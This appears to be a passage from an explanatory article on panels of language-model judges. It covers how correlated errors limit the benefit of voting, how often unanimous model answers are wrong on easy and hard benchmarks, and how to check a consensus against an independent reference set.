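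A panel with a low effective number can still outperform every one of its members, as the *SynthAVE* panel did. Kohli's panel did worse than its best judge on one data set, with an accuracy of 77.7% against 84.2%. The formula assumes voters of equal quality, whereas in a real panel several weaker judges can outvote a strong one. Gorbett and colleagues make a related point about pairs of models, which is that their shared errors depend on each model's error rate as well as on $r$. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and $r$ is 0.4, both accept 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of them. Halving $r$ would reduce this to 2.8%, while halving both error rates at the same $r$ would reduce it to 2.2%.

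### What pairwise correlations leave out

The formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote or the risk that every judge is wrong. In the following example, three judges are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, so the effective number of judges is always 3.

| How the errors fall | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% | 50% |
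| Always none or exactly two judges wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Always exactly one or all three wrong | 25% | 25% |

(In the last two rows, each of the four possible patterns occurs a quarter of the time.)

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models all failed the same mathematics problem. All 67 failed 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between models predicted about 2%. No vote or other method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

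### How often unanimous answers are wrong

Agreement is still evidence of accuracy. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items on which they were unanimous and 63.1% of the others. But they were unanimously wrong on 29 of 1,000 items, and nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Unanimous answers are much less reliable when the questions are hard. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight matched, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three ordinary benchmarks and 79% of the time on a much harder one. A single model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.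 Consistency still predicted correctness in every comparison Ding made, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

One way to test a consensus without an answer key is to show the models evidence against it. In *Unanimously Wrong*, retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 3% to 6% of the correct ones. The test therefore helps to separate wrong answers from correct ones, but most of the wrong answers survived it.

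The remaining option is to check some of the agreed answers against a source that doesn't share the models' errors, which can be hard to find. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set have the same biases as the judges, corrections based on it will be wrong without any sign of it. An answer key can also be needlessly strict. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave an energy as 1,900 kJ per mole and were marked wrong because the key gave the same quantity per gram.

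Even with a good source, the check needs a fairly large sample. Gun's readers checked 120 filings that had no loan contract attached and that all four models had marked "no", and found no ordinary covenant test in any of them. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have had to read about 370 such filings without finding an error.
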